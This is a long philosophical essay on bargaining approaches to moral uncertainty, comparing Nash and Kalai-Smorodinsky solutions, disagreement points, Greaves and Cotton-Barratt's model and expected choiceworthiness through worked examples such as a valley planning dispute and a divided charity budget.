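| Random dictatorship | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.583, 0.5625) | (0.583, 0.5625) |
| Status quo (scattered plots) | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.433, 0.675) | (0.433, 0.675) |

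The two rules choose the same outcome whenever the relevant frontier is a single straight line from the point where one party gains nothing to the point where the other gains nothing. Along such a line, the fractions of their ideal gains that the two parties receive add up to 1, so if one party gets s, the other gets 1 − s. The Nash product is then proportional to s(1 − s), which is largest when s is one half, and the fractions are equal at that same point. If the parties have weights w and 1 − w, both rules give s = w. With the quarry as the fallback, the relevant frontier includes the bend at M, where the fractions add up to 1.2, and the rules choose different outcomes.

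In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics describe two siblings who must divide ten euros. A legal fight would waste seven and leave two for one sibling and one for the other. Both rules split the seven euros equally, so the siblings get 5.5 and 4.5.

In the valley, as long as the agreement stays on the line between C and M, the wilderness party's share under the Nash rule rises by 0.05 if its own fallback utility rises by 0.1, and falls by 0.067 if the housing party's fallback utility rises by 0.1. The wilderness party does so badly under the status quo because its own fallback is poor and the housing party's is good.

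*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) uses the Nash product to model agreement between groups. It says that choosing a disagreement point is not a significant assumption, because a modeller can stipulate the utilities there. In the valley dispute, however, changing those utilities moves the wilderness party's share between 0.433 and 0.667, with the options, weights and rule unchanged. Small errors in the disagreement point may also fail to cancel out. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which moving the disagreement point to a random point nearby lowers one player's expected payoff under both rules.

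### Adding utilities with and without a floor

If the range of the options sets each party's scale, the relative utilitarian solution does not depend on the fallback, so it selects the compact town in all three cases. When the fallback is random dictatorship or the status quo, the housing party then gets 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would get without an agreement.

An obvious repair is to consider only the points that no party likes less than the fallback. Between (0.5, 0.625) and (0.667, 0.5), the sum of the utilities is 1 + 0.25x, where x is the wilderness party's utility, so the maximum is a corner solution at (0.667, 0.5). The wilderness party takes all the gain, and the housing party gets exactly what the coin toss would have given it. Using the status quo as the fallback leads to the same point, because it also gives the housing party 0.5.

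Peitler's version of the rule does depend on the fallback, because it measures each party's utility from there. Each party's rescaled utility is the fraction it gets of its ideal gain. On a straight frontier these fractions always add up to 1, so every agreement between the two corners ties for first place. Peitler allows a coin toss to break ties, and a toss between the two corners would give each party the same expected utility as the Nash solution. But with the status quo as a fixed fallback, a weight even slightly above one half for the wilderness party gives that party the whole gain.

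### Five candidates

The anti-utopia point gives every party the lowest utility it can get from a stated set of options. For A, M and C it is (0, 0), the same pair of numbers as the quarry. It is attractive because it requires only the options and how the parties rank them. It also leaves the whole frontier open to bargaining, because no party prefers the fallback to any option. But it may not correspond to any possible outcome, since a single option is rarely the worst for everybody.

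The anti-utopia point is also sensitive to terrible options. If the reservoir that floods a town counts as an option, the point falls to (0, −2). The Nash product is then 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 for the compact town and 1 × 2 = 2 for a wild valley, so the wilderness party gets the whole valley. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking each party's worst outcome from the Pareto frontier only, which excludes the reservoir.

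This does not remove every extreme option. A plan to keep the valley wild and also demolish the nearest town, worth (1.1, −2), would be on the frontier because it is the wilderness party's favourite. The anti-utopia point would again be (0, −2), and the Nash solution would again leave the whole valley wild, so the wilderness party would get more of the valley because it would also have liked to demolish a town.

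Inaction has the advantage of being a real outcome. If an agent's deliberations break down, nothing may happen for a while, and the agent can often find out what that would lead to. But the result of the bargaining then depends on circumstances that have no bearing on which value system deserves more influence. If the mining permit had lapsed, inaction would leave the valley wild, and the wilderness party would win even with a credence of one per cent. For many choices it is also unclear what would count as doing nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a related fallback, the option that is best apart from moral considerations. Most agents could identify that option, but a moral theory's bargaining position would then depend on how well the theory happened to fit the agent's self-interest.

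The status quo is easier to defend as the fallback between people than between moral theories. People, unlike theories, make plans around existing arrangements, and a change that leaves none of them worse off is easier to justify to each of them. In the valley, the status quo gives the housing party its best result of the three, 0.675, only because an earlier council started selling plots. If that decision was a mistake according to both value systems, it is odd that it should still help the housing party in the compromise between them. Even between people, the status quo may include old injustices, and if it is the fallback, those who benefit from them could refuse to give them up without compensation.

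*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, offers some support for random dictatorship. The participants were trying to make precise a proposal by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, in which each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates trade support and then vote. They believe an option's chance of adoption equals its share of the votes, although the parliament always adopts the option with the most votes. If the delegates make no deals, each votes for its own theory's favourite and expects a credence-weighted lottery over the theories' favourites. One participant concluded that the set-up already specifies what happens without trade, and could not see how to justify any other fallback.

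Outside the parliament, the lottery still has practical merits. It is feasible wherever the agent can draw lots, it needs only the options and the credences, and a bad option such as the reservoir has no effect on it. It also protects minorities. Participants in the 2014 discussion reported that if an AI that combines several value systems by voting builds a more powerful successor, a majority may vote for one that represents only themselves. If every party must receive at least its expected utility from the lottery, the majority cannot exclude the others without offering them something as good.

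Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that random dictatorship has no definite value if a theory ranks several options equal first while other theories distinguish between them. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, solves this for two players by requiring the winner of the draw to break ties in the loser's favour.

A more serious difficulty is that the lottery depends on what each party would do with complete control. If the wilderness party's favourite is the plan to demolish the nearest town, the coin toss is worth (0.55, −0.5), and the Nash agreement moves from (0.583, 0.5625) to (0.9, 0.2). The wilderness party gains by having a more destructive favourite, and a spoiler, which sincerely wants terrible outcomes for the others, would gain even more.

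It is also debatable whether a lottery is a fair starting point for theories. Peitler considers an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people, and argues that much of the appeal of tossing a coin comes from things a theory of bargaining should set aside. People may value being treated symmetrically, a coin can settle a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. The first reason doesn't apply to theories, which cannot resent a procedure. An agent worried about their own bias might still use a lottery to guard against it. But as a fallback, the coin toss only sets the parties' minimum shares, and nobody needs to toss the coin if the parties agree.

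Another participant in the 2014 discussion proposed an ordinary decent life as the minimum. Under this proposal, no theory should do worse by its own standards than it would if the agent were kind to family, gave something to good causes, told white lies, cheated a little on taxes and did not murder anyone. This fallback would exclude agreements that are appalling by the standards of common-sense morality, whatever the other theories offered in exchange. But it gives common-sense morality a strong bargaining position, since that theory loses little if there is no agreement, and puts a theory on which ordinary life is a serious moral failure in a weak one. What counts as decent also varies between societies, and in a slave-owning society it might have included owning slaves. Using this fallback therefore requires settling part of the moral question before the theories bargain about the rest.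 A planning decision about a valley may also have no ordinary decent answer.

The choice among these fallbacks matters less when one option is a very good compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. One moral view gives all the animals equal status, and the other counts a canary's life as a quarter of a giraffe's. Listing each option's value under the first view and then the second, blocking the giraffes' shaft gives (10, 10), blocking the canaries' shaft gives (20, 5), and blocking neither, which saves most of both groups, gives (16, 8). Partly blocking both shafts kills all the animals and gives (0, 0). With equal credences in the two views, random dictatorship gives (15, 7.5). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select blocking neither shaft, whether the fallback is partly blocking both or random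 dictatorship.

### Counting credence twice

Random dictatorship already favours the more probable theory, because that theory's preferred option is more likely to win the lottery. If the agent also weights the gains by credence, the more probable theory seems to benefit twice.

Suppose the agent's credence in the wilderness party is 0.8. With the quarry as the fallback and credences as weights, the Nash solution is M, (0.8, 0.4), as before. Random dictatorship is worth (0.8, 0.2) at this credence, and if it is the fallback, the possible agreements run from M to (0.9, 0.2). If the parties bargain as equals, they agree on the midpoint, (0.85, 0.3). If credences also weight the gains, the wilderness party gets 80 per cent of its ideal gain and the agreement is (0.88, 0.24), which gives the housing party only 0.04 more than the lottery does.

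In the 2014 discussion, one participant held that theories should bargain as equals, with a credence-weighted lottery as the fallback, and that the more probable theory should have extra bargaining power only if the fallback is neutral. Kaczmarek and colleagues follow the same pattern. They use credence to set each theory's share of the resources and the symmetric Nash solution to divide any gains from trade.

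The participant illustrated the difference with a frontier shaped like a quarter circle of radius 1 and credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Equal bargaining from the lottery, which gives (0.9, 0.1), leads to about (0.96, 0.29). The participant gave (0.98, 0.16) for weighted bargaining from (0, 0), and inferred that equal bargaining from the lottery tends to be better for the less probable theory. The second figure is a miscalculation, because the weighted product x⁹y is largest at about (0.95, 0.32). The less probable theory therefore does slightly better under weighted bargaining from (0, 0). The same is true in the valley when the credences are 0.8 and 0.2. With equal credences in the valley, however, the housing party does better with random dictatorship as the fallback, so neither method consistently favours the weaker side.

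There is a good argument for using credences in both places. Suppose eight of ten people share the wilderness party's values and two share the housing party's. Random dictatorship picks one of the ten at random, and the Nash product then includes each person's gain once. The wilderness party's gain therefore appears eight times and the housing party's twice, though each person counts equally. Making the two groups bargain as equals would give each supporter of housing four times the influence of a supporter of wilderness. In the parliamentary model, delegates take the place of people, and the 2014 discussion reached the same result, since a product over all delegates gives each theory an exponent proportional to its credence.

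Equal bargaining also makes the result depend again on how theories are counted. Suppose the agent notices that the wilderness party has two versions, each with a credence of 0.4, which agree entirely about the valley. The random dictatorship point is still (0.8, 0.2). With three equal bargainers, however, the wilderness side gets two thirds of its ideal gain instead of half, and the agreement moves from (0.85, 0.3) to (0.867, 0.267). Using credences as exponents again avoids the problem.

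Esteban and Sákovics offer a different reason for using the same weights twice. They object that standard bargaining theory does not link the parties' power to determine the fallback with their power in dividing what remains. In their example, the siblings first agree that the stronger will take two euros and the weaker one, which is what each could get from a legal fight. That leaves seven euros in dispute. A fight over the seven would again favour the stronger sibling by two to one, so they keep making partial agreements on those terms until nothing is left. The siblings end up with 6.67 and 3.33 euros instead of 5.5 and 4.5.

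Soileau applies a similar procedure to random dictatorship with even odds. The first lottery excludes some agreements, and a second lottery between the parties' favourites among the remaining ones becomes the new fallback. In the valley with equal weights, the second lottery is already on the frontier, at (0.583, 0.5625). With odds of four to one, it gives an 80 per cent chance of (0.9, 0.2) and a 20 per cent chance of M, which averages to (0.88, 0.24). Using credence for both the fallback and the gains gives the same result. Anyone who prefers equal bargaining has to explain why the odds should change between the two lotteries.

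For these reasons, when random dictatorship is the fallback, it seems more consistent to use credences both to set the fallback and to divide the gains. An agent who wants to give an improbable theory more influence can choose a neutral fallback, so that credence affects only the division of the gains.

### Threats and fair baselines

In real negotiations, the parties can often change the fallback themselves. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats. Each player first commits to what he will do if negotiations fail, and the two commitments determine the disagreement point. The players then reach the Nash solution from that point.

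Suppose the wilderness party is a group of campaigners, and the fallback is the coin toss at (0.5, 0.5). The campaigners commit to blocking the roads if the talks fail, which would lower their own fallback utility to 0.4 and the housing party's to 0.2. The agreement moves from (0.583, 0.5625) to (0.733, 0.45), without the campaigners having to block any roads. On this part of the frontier, a threat benefits the campaigners if it would lower the housing party's fallback utility by more than three quarters as much as their own. The housing party can make threats too, so Nash looked for a pair of threats in which neither side could do better by changing its own.

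Such a threat works only if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out, even if doing so hurts them too. Nash's model assumes that players are bound by their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend the analysis in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* to players who deal with each other indefinitely and can make contracts, and find that enforcement is much less of a problem there. Both models describe what rational players would agree to, without addressing whether the agreement would be fair.

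The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite thought game theory also applied to fairness. In a lecture published in 1955, he imagined two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who live on either side of a thin wall and have the same free hour each evening. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet. Each would like to play undisturbed, but Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew about three fifths of the evenings, because he has less to fear if cooperation breaks down.

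John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing things according to "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. In his view, principles of justice must rest on relevant features of people and their situations, and the capacity to intimidate or coerce is not one of them. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), kept the idea that morality is a rational bargain but required that, with some exceptions, nobody enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. He thought rational people would have no reason to keep an agreement that merely continued earlier coercion. For two parties, his bargaining rule gives the same answer as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so he disagreed with Braithwaite chiefly about where bargaining may begin.

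Nash's variable threats do not carry over to theories in one person's mind, because a theory cannot commit itself to a threat such as blocking a road. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that the imaginary delegates do not engage in blackmail, and in the 2014 discussion Yudkowsky wanted delegates that would not threaten to adopt a very bad policy to gain leverage. In a formal bargain, a designer can prevent such threats by fixing the disagreement point independently of the parties' strategies.

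Braithwaite's case is harder to dismiss, because Matthew's advantage comes from his preferences about what happens without cooperation, without his needing to threaten anyone. Moral theories also rank the outcomes of not cooperating. Suppose rare birds nest in abandoned quarries, so the quarry is worth 0.2 to the wilderness party instead of 0. The Nash agreement moves from (0.667, 0.5) to (0.767, 0.425). The housing party gets less because its opponent minds the quarry less, even though neither party wants a quarry and the agreement prevents one.

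Rawls's demand for relevance still applies here, even though there is no intimidation. A theory is not more likely to be true because quarries are only mildly bad by its standards, and having less to lose from a bad outcome would not normally be a reason to give it more influence over the decision. Random dictatorship avoids this problem, since the parties' opinions of the quarry do not affect it, but it rewards parties whose favourite options are extreme.

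Gauthier's argument about keeping agreements also fails for theories, because a single agent carries out the decision and there are no separate parties who could break the agreement. His baseline is also difficult to translate. If either theory were absent, the agent would follow the other, so the baseline would be (1, 1), which no option can match. The proportional shares of Kaczmarek and colleagues are a closer equivalent, at least for divisible resources, because each theory has a share that may not be reassigned to the others.

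All of these arguments also apply when the parties are people. People can make threats before anyone extrapolates their wishes, and those who would be worse off under an agreement because of earlier coercion have a reason to resist it. A designer who uses the existing balance of power as the fallback therefore needs to justify letting it shape the agreement.

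## Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model: when moral theories strike a Nash bargain

When the parties are moral theories in one person's mind, nobody can make threats, and the modeller chooses the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the weighted Nash solution, with the agent's credences in the theories as the weights. They leave the fallback, or disagreement point, open as far as possible and examine which results depend on it.

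### Two options

In the simplest disputes, two theories each prefer a different one of two options. In the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves describes somebody with 90 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable to refraining, and 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. With only two options, each theory's preference gives only an order, so the utility gap between them can be set to 1 for both theories. Listing the permissive theory's utility first, eating meat is (1, 0) and eating salad instead is (0, 1).

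Suppose the fallback is the anti-utopia point, (0, 0). If q is the probability of eating meat, the theories gain q and 1 − q, and the Nash solution maximizes q^0.9 × (1 − q)^0.1. The logarithm of this product has slope 0.9/q − 0.1/(1 − q), which is positive below q = 0.9 and negative above it, so the product is largest at q = 0.9. The agent should therefore draw lots and eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent. The same calculation works for any credences, so with two opposed options and this fallback, the Nash solution is always random dictatorship.

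Greaves reaches the same verdict in her slides by using random dictatorship as the fallback. All lotteries between meat and salad lie on one downward-sloping line, so any move away from the fallback benefits one theory and harms the other. The theories therefore can't agree on a change, and the fallback is the outcome.

Under MEC, this agent should probably refrain, because so much is at stake if eating meat is seriously wrong. The two-option bargain cannot take this into account, so its verdict would be the same if eating meat were only a minor breach of etiquette under the stricter theory. The verdict is also hard to follow. If the draw selects eating meat, the agent still has the same options and credences as before, so the model recommends drawing again. The agent has to treat the first draw as binding, but the model provides no reason to do so.

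For other disagreement points, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt extend the line through the two options in both directions, until each end reaches a point where one theory gets only its fallback utility, and then find the random dictatorship point of the extended line. The Nash product rises towards this point from either side, so the solution is the available point closest to it. In the dinner example, the two theories' utilities add up to 1 everywhere along the line. If the fallback gives the permissive theory d₁ and the strict one d₂, then 1 − d₁ − d₂ is left to divide, and the permissive theory's utility at the random dictatorship point is d₁ + 0.9 × (1 − d₁ − d₂).

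| Fallback (permissive, strict) | Permissive theory's target | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.9 | Meat with a 90 per cent chance |
| (−2, 0) | 0.7 | Meat with a 70 per cent chance |
| (−19, 0) | −1 | Salad |
| (0, −1) | 1.8 | Meat |

In the last two rows, the target lies beyond the available options, so the solution is the pure option that one theory ranks highest.

### When a credence of one per cent is enough

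A theory with very little credence can win in this way. To find out when, start from salad and shift a tiny probability ε to meat. Let D₁ be the amount by which the permissive theory prefers meat to salad, and G₁ the amount by which it prefers salad to the fallback. The shift raises its gain by the fraction εD₁/G₁. Let D₂ be the amount by which the strict theory prefers salad to meat, and G₂ the amount by which it prefers salad to the fallback. Its gain falls by the fraction εD₂/G₂. The Nash solution weights these fractions by the credences p₁ and p₂, so the shift does not help if p₁D₁/G₁ is at most p₂D₂/G₂. Rearranging gives

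p₂/p₁ ≥ (D₁/G₁) × (G₂/D₂).

The logarithm of the product curves downwards, so if a tiny shift does not increase the product, no larger one will. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state the condition as a strict inequality, but equality is enough.

Suppose the agent's credence in the strict theory is only 0.01, and the fallback is to order the meat and leave it on the plate. Under the strict theory, the objection is to buying meat, so the fallback is as bad as eating it. Under the permissive theory, meat and salad differ little, but going hungry is a real loss, and the fallback is 200 units worse than salad. The disagreement point is therefore (−200, 0), with the permissive theory's utility first. The left side of the condition is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, which exceeds the right side, 1/200 × 1/1 = 0.005, so the bargain selects salad outright.

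Going from salad to meat would raise the permissive theory's gain by only half a per cent, from 200 to 201, and would reduce the strict theory's gain to zero. With these credences, the bargain includes some chance of meat only if the permissive theory ranks the fallback less than 99 units below salad.

Under MEC, a theory with one per cent credence prevails if it has more than 99 times as much at stake as its rival. The overall size of its stakes makes no difference under the Nash solution, where it prevails because its rival has so much to lose from the fallback. It cannot prevail this way when there are two options and the fallback is the anti-utopia point or random dictatorship.

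Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the result as a possible case of fanaticism, in which a theory that the agent almost certainly rejects dictates the decision. In their example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. Under MEC, she should devote nearly all her time and money to helping them. Suppose instead that she bargains over helping people and helping insects, with doing nothing as the fallback. If insects do not matter, helping them is about as good as doing nothing, and if they do, helping people is only trivially better than doing nothing by comparison. The fallback is then close to the anti-utopia point, and she helps insects with a probability roughly equal to her credence that they matter.

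Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that scale invariance keeps the Nash solution from being fanatical. It does stop an improbable theory from dominating by assigning enormous values, but the strict theory determines the choice at dinner without them. Whether this is objectionable depends on the case. Ordering the salad looks like reasonable caution, but the same numbers could apply to a decision to spend one's life on insects. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it unclear whether the condition holds in the real cases that people worry about, and they leave open whether fanaticism is a fault.

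The choice of options can produce such a fallback by accident. The agent could leave the meat on the plate, so that might appear on the list of options. If the fallback is the anti-utopia point of the whole list, adding this option moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−200, 0) and raises the chance of salad from one per cent to certainty, even though nobody would choose the added option.

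### A hopeless grant application

The same problem arises in Abdullah's grant programme, which has more than two serious options. The utilities, with the all-species theory's first, are (10, 10) for cash transfers, (20, 0) for leaflets, (15, 9) for disease eradication and (−50, 0) for the rat experiments. The two theories have equal credence.

Suppose nobody had applied to inject rats. The lowest utilities among the other three grants are 10 for the all-species theory and 0 for the humans-only theory, so the anti-utopia point is (10, 0). Eradication then has a product of gains of 5 × 9 = 45. Transfers and leaflets both have a product of 0, and no lottery has a higher product than eradication. Adding the rat application lowers the anti-utopia point to (−50, 0). The products become 600 for transfers and 585 for eradication, the same as when the rat experiments were the fallback, so the money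 goes to transfers.

The size of the change depends on how bad the hopeless application is. If the all-species theory assigns −30 to the rat experiments, the solution is still eradication. Between −30 and −40 it is a lottery between eradication and transfers, and at −40 or below it is transfers alone.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it very plausible that Abdullah should decide as if he had never received the rat application. They propose that adding or removing an option off the Pareto frontier should not affect the choice among the others. The model meets this condition if the anti-utopia point is set using only options on the frontier. The lowest utilities there are 10 and 0 with or without the rats, so Abdullah funds eradication either way. Random dictatorship as the fallback also meets the condition. It gives utilities of (15, 5) here, and Abdullah then funds eradication with probability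 7/9 and leaflets with probability 2/9.

MEC has the same weakness if it uses the available options to set the exchange rate between theories. Without the rats, each theory's utilities cover a range of 10. When each theory's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, eradication scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, and each of the other grants scores 1. With the rats, the all-species theory's range is 70, and transfers beat eradication by 1.857 to 1.829. Adding the rats also switches the choice from eradication to transfers if the agent equalizes variances instead of ranges. The same repair works for MEC, since the agent can measure the range or variance over the frontier only. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the two approaches roughly equal on this point.

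### Jenny's two choices

Their more serious objection concerns how an agent divides life into decisions. Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Each pair of utilities lists the utilitarian one first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
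|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Each theory assigns far higher stakes to one choice than to the other. Under utilitarianism, the donation makes a difference of 19 and the killing a difference of 1. Under common-sense morality, these numbers are swapped.

If Jenny bargains over the killing by itself, she has two opposed options and equal credences, so the Nash solution is to toss a coin. The same is true of the donation. With two separate tosses, each combination has a one in four chance, and the expected utilities are (0, 0). In one of these combinations, she kills somebody and gives the money to homeless people, which both theories rank close to the bottom.

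If she bargains over both choices at once, she has four options. The frontier runs from (10, −10) through (9, 9) to (−10, 10), so its anti-utopia point is (−10, −10). With that point as the fallback, letting two die and giving to reduce extinction risk, worth (9, 9), has a product of gains of 19 × 19 = 361, the highest of any option or lottery. It wins with this fallback for any credence in utilitarianism from 0.05 to 0.95. It also wins if the fallback is random dictatorship, worth (0, 0).

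Bargaining over both choices together restores some of the sensitivity to stakes that was missing when the agent considered dinner alone. Each theory can rank the killing against other choices on its own scale, so the agent can defer to each theory on the issue that is unusually important by that theory's standards.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take the difference between (0, 0) and (9, 9) as an objection to the Nash solution. They call Jenny's separate choices "small worlds" and the combined choice a grander one. Ideally, an agent would solve the grandest problem, which covers everything the agent will ever decide, but nobody can formulate it. Agents have to work with smaller problems, and no way of dividing their decisions is privileged. A usable theory should therefore give much the same advice under many different divisions.

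They say that MEC has no direct counterpart to this problem, provided every theory treats the issues as separable. That is true if the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed. Suppose one unit in the table is worth the same for both theories. Then killing one person instead of letting two die brings a utilitarian gain of 1 and a common-sense loss of 19, so Jenny lets two die. The same comparison for the donation favours reducing extinction risk, so she reaches (9, 9) without considering the choices together.

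But if she scales each theory from 0 to 1 separately for each decision, both theories always have one unit at stake, and with equal credences she faces two ties. If her credence in utilitarianism is 0.51, she kills one person and gives to reduce extinction risk, a pair of choices worth (10, −10). MEC avoids the small-worlds problem only if the exchange rate comes from a wider set of choices or from a direct comparison of the theories.

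### How much the bargain should cover

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) accepts that the scope of the bargain matters but does not count this against bargaining. His example is a student with 40 per cent credence in a theory that prioritizes reducing existential risk and 60 per cent in one that prioritizes alleviating poverty. The student must choose between careers in AI safety research and international development, and decide where to donate. Taken separately, each choice suggests a 40–60 split, but someone who divides a career this way is unlikely to do well in either field. If the theories bargain over both choices together, the student can specialize in one career and donate considerably more to the other cause. For example, if the career and the donations counted as equal resources, a career in development with 80 per cent of the donations going to AI safety would give each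 theory its proportional share.

Plant also relies on larger bargains to get a sensible verdict about meat. The theory that permits eating meat gives up the steak, which it barely favours, and gets something in return later, such as more charity work from the agent. A defender who wants bargaining to reflect the stakes therefore has to prefer larger bargains to smaller ones. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who include Plant, likewise think that each choice in a series should give priority to the theories that see more at stake in it than in the others, and they describe small worlds as the main challenge for bargaining.

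He replies that planning a life is complicated even for people without moral doubts, and that nobody concludes from this that they should follow simplistic rules. This is right about the student, whose choices interact because a career is hard to divide, but it is less convincing about Jenny. If she were sure of either theory, she could decide about the killing and the donation separately and lose nothing, because neither affects the value of the other. Under the Nash solution, what she should do about one depends on the other.

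An agent can partly remedy this by working out the large bargain once, dividing each theory's credence by its gain under that agreement, and using the results to weight the theories' utilities. The inequality behind the Nash solution's minimum shares implies that the solution also maximizes this weighted sum. If the theories treat the decisions as separable, the agent can then settle each decision by choosing the option with the highest weighted sum. In the bargain over both of Jenny's choices, the theories have equal credence and each gains 19, so their utilities get equal weight. She can let two people die on Monday and give to reduce extinction risk on Friday without bargaining again.

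When the large bargain is a lottery, these rates leave some options tied and do not give the odds for choosing among them. They also require more foresight than MEC with equal ranges, because setting them requires knowing the agreement itself, while MEC needs only the best and worst that each theory could get over all the decisions.

Treating the agent's whole life as one decision would avoid the inconsistency, because there would be no other way of dividing it to compare. But the agent would have to know what to include, and even a remote possibility can change what she should do in other cases. Suppose Jenny also expects an invitation to join a massacre. By some far-fetched calculation, utilitarianism favours joining by 0.1 units, while common-sense morality favours refusing by 400. With the frontier's anti-utopia point as the fallback, refusing, letting two die and giving to reduce extinction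 risk brings gains of 19 and 419, for a product of 7,961. Refusing, killing one person and making the same donation brings gains of 20 and 400, for a product of 8,000. Under the Nash bargain, Jenny should therefore kill one person because she will refuse to join a massacre.

Random dictatorship as the fallback gives the same verdict, as does MEC if each theory is scaled by its range over all three decisions. Including the massacre makes common-sense morality's stake in the single killing small compared with everything else it gets. An MEC agent who could compare the theories directly, with one unit in the table worth the same for both, would still let two die. For other agents, leaving an unlikely choice out of the calculation may reverse the verdict on a choice they face today, so they cannot assume that an approximation to the all-inclusive decision is close.

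Another problem arises when credences change between choices. Suppose Jenny lets two people die on Monday as part of a bargain over both choices, and by Friday her credence in common-sense morality has risen to 0.9. A new bargain over the donation alone would give homeless people a 90 per cent chance of the money, but a bargain over both choices at the new credence would still put the money towards reducing extinction risk. She has to decide whether utilitarianism's concession on Monday still counts.

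Plant suggests that a theory which gets its way by force now can expect no cooperation later, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side can punish the other for a betrayal. The threat of losing cooperation explains why people keep bargains, but a theory cannot withhold anything from the agent who holds it. Jenny can decide to keep a record of past concessions and honour them. Her choice on Friday would then depend on what she did on Monday, even if Monday's decision no longer affects the consequences of the donation.

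### Two verdicts on MEC

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. Their two main reasons are small worlds and the fact that, under the Nash solution, tossing a suitably weighted coin for a whole charity budget is just as good as splitting the budget. They think neither approach has the advantage in handling hopeless options, and that the most plausible way to resist their conclusion is to appeal to fanaticism, since the Nash solution is somewhat less prone to it. In the abstract of a 2023 working paper, they still preferred MEC.

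Greaves and Cotton-Barratt withdraw that preference in the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024. In its abstract, they present the model as a way of making Bostrom's parliament precise, with bargaining but without voting. They say that it behaves in many of the ways people had hoped, but that the same is true of a version of MEC that sets the exchange rate from the structure of each theory's own scale. It now seems to them an open question which of the two is better.

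The small-worlds argument supports this more cautious verdict better than the earlier one. The version of MEC that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare with the Nash solution has the same problem whenever the agent resets the scales for each decision. If the agent sets the scales once from a wide range of choices, they depend on what that range includes, as the massacre shows. A version that compares the theories directly has neither fault, but bargaining was attractive because there is no agreed way to make such comparisons.

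In her slides, Greaves raises a problem that is easier to fix. On a theory that rates every outcome as equally good, no agreement is better than the fallback. If the agent has any credence in such a theory, every Nash product is zero and the model gives almost no guidance. The obvious fix is to leave the theory out, since it ranks no option above another. MEC with equal ranges needs the same fix, because a theory with a range of zero cannot be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

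Plant tentatively prefers bargaining to MEC. He values that bargaining resists fanaticism and supports dividing resources between causes, but he is unsure whether it can explain why an agent should study ethics. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in one theory and 40 per cent in another, and suspects that further study would lead to an even split. The first theory would lose influence, so it would oppose the study in the bargaining.

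The example is flawed, because an agent who expects good arguments to produce an even split should already be at an even split. Correcting this flaw largely removes the conflict. A delegate who is certain of a theory should expect sound arguments to favour it, and so expect study to raise credence in it on average. Both delegates then have reason to support study, as long as they agree that moral arguments tend to lead towards the truth.

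## Dividing a charity budget: splits, lotteries and proportional shares

Many donors who are unsure which cause matters most give to several. Kaczmarek and colleagues point to the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised billions of dollars and seem to do this. On their view, the size of each gift should match the donor's credence in the theory that recommends it.

A donor has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours charity A and 40 per cent in one that favours charity C. Under each theory, money given to its favoured charity has value at a constant rate, and money given to the other has none. If the whole budget is 1 and the donor gives *a* to A and the rest to C, the theories' utilities are *a* and 1 − *a*.

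MEC gives little support for a split. Suppose the whole budget would do k times as much good at A, according to the first theory, as at C, according to the second. The expected choiceworthiness is then 0.6ka + 0.4(1 − a). This rises with a if k is above 2/3, so the donor should give everything to A, and falls if k is below 2/3, so the donor should give everything to C. If k is exactly 2/3, all divisions are equally good, including a 60/40 split.

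MEC can favour a split if returns diminish, so that the first pounds given to a charity do more good than the last. But Plant notes that this reason for splitting doesn't depend on moral doubt, since it also applies to a donor who is certain of one theory. It is also weak for most private donors, because their gifts are small compared with what a cause already receives.

With (0, 0) as the fallback and credences as weights, the Nash solution maximizes a^0.6 × (1 − a)^0.4. As in the choice between meat and salad, each share equals the credence at the maximum, so the donor gives 60 per cent to A and 40 per cent to C, whatever k is.

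### Splitting the money or drawing lots for it

The donor could also draw lots for the whole budget, with a 60 per cent chance that A wins. The expected utilities are again 0.6 and 0.4, so the Nash solution ranks the draw and the split equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their giving would be just as happy to draw lots. They think MEC handles the case better. In their view, either the theories do not value money at a constant rate, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one charity, even if it seems better at first.

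A donor who splits the budget to avoid wasting all of it should like the draw even less than giving everything to A, yet the Nash solution ranks the draw higher. Suppose one of the two theories is true. A split then guarantees that at least 40 per cent of the money goes to the right charity. Giving everything to A has a 40 per cent chance of wasting it all, and the draw has a 48 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6).

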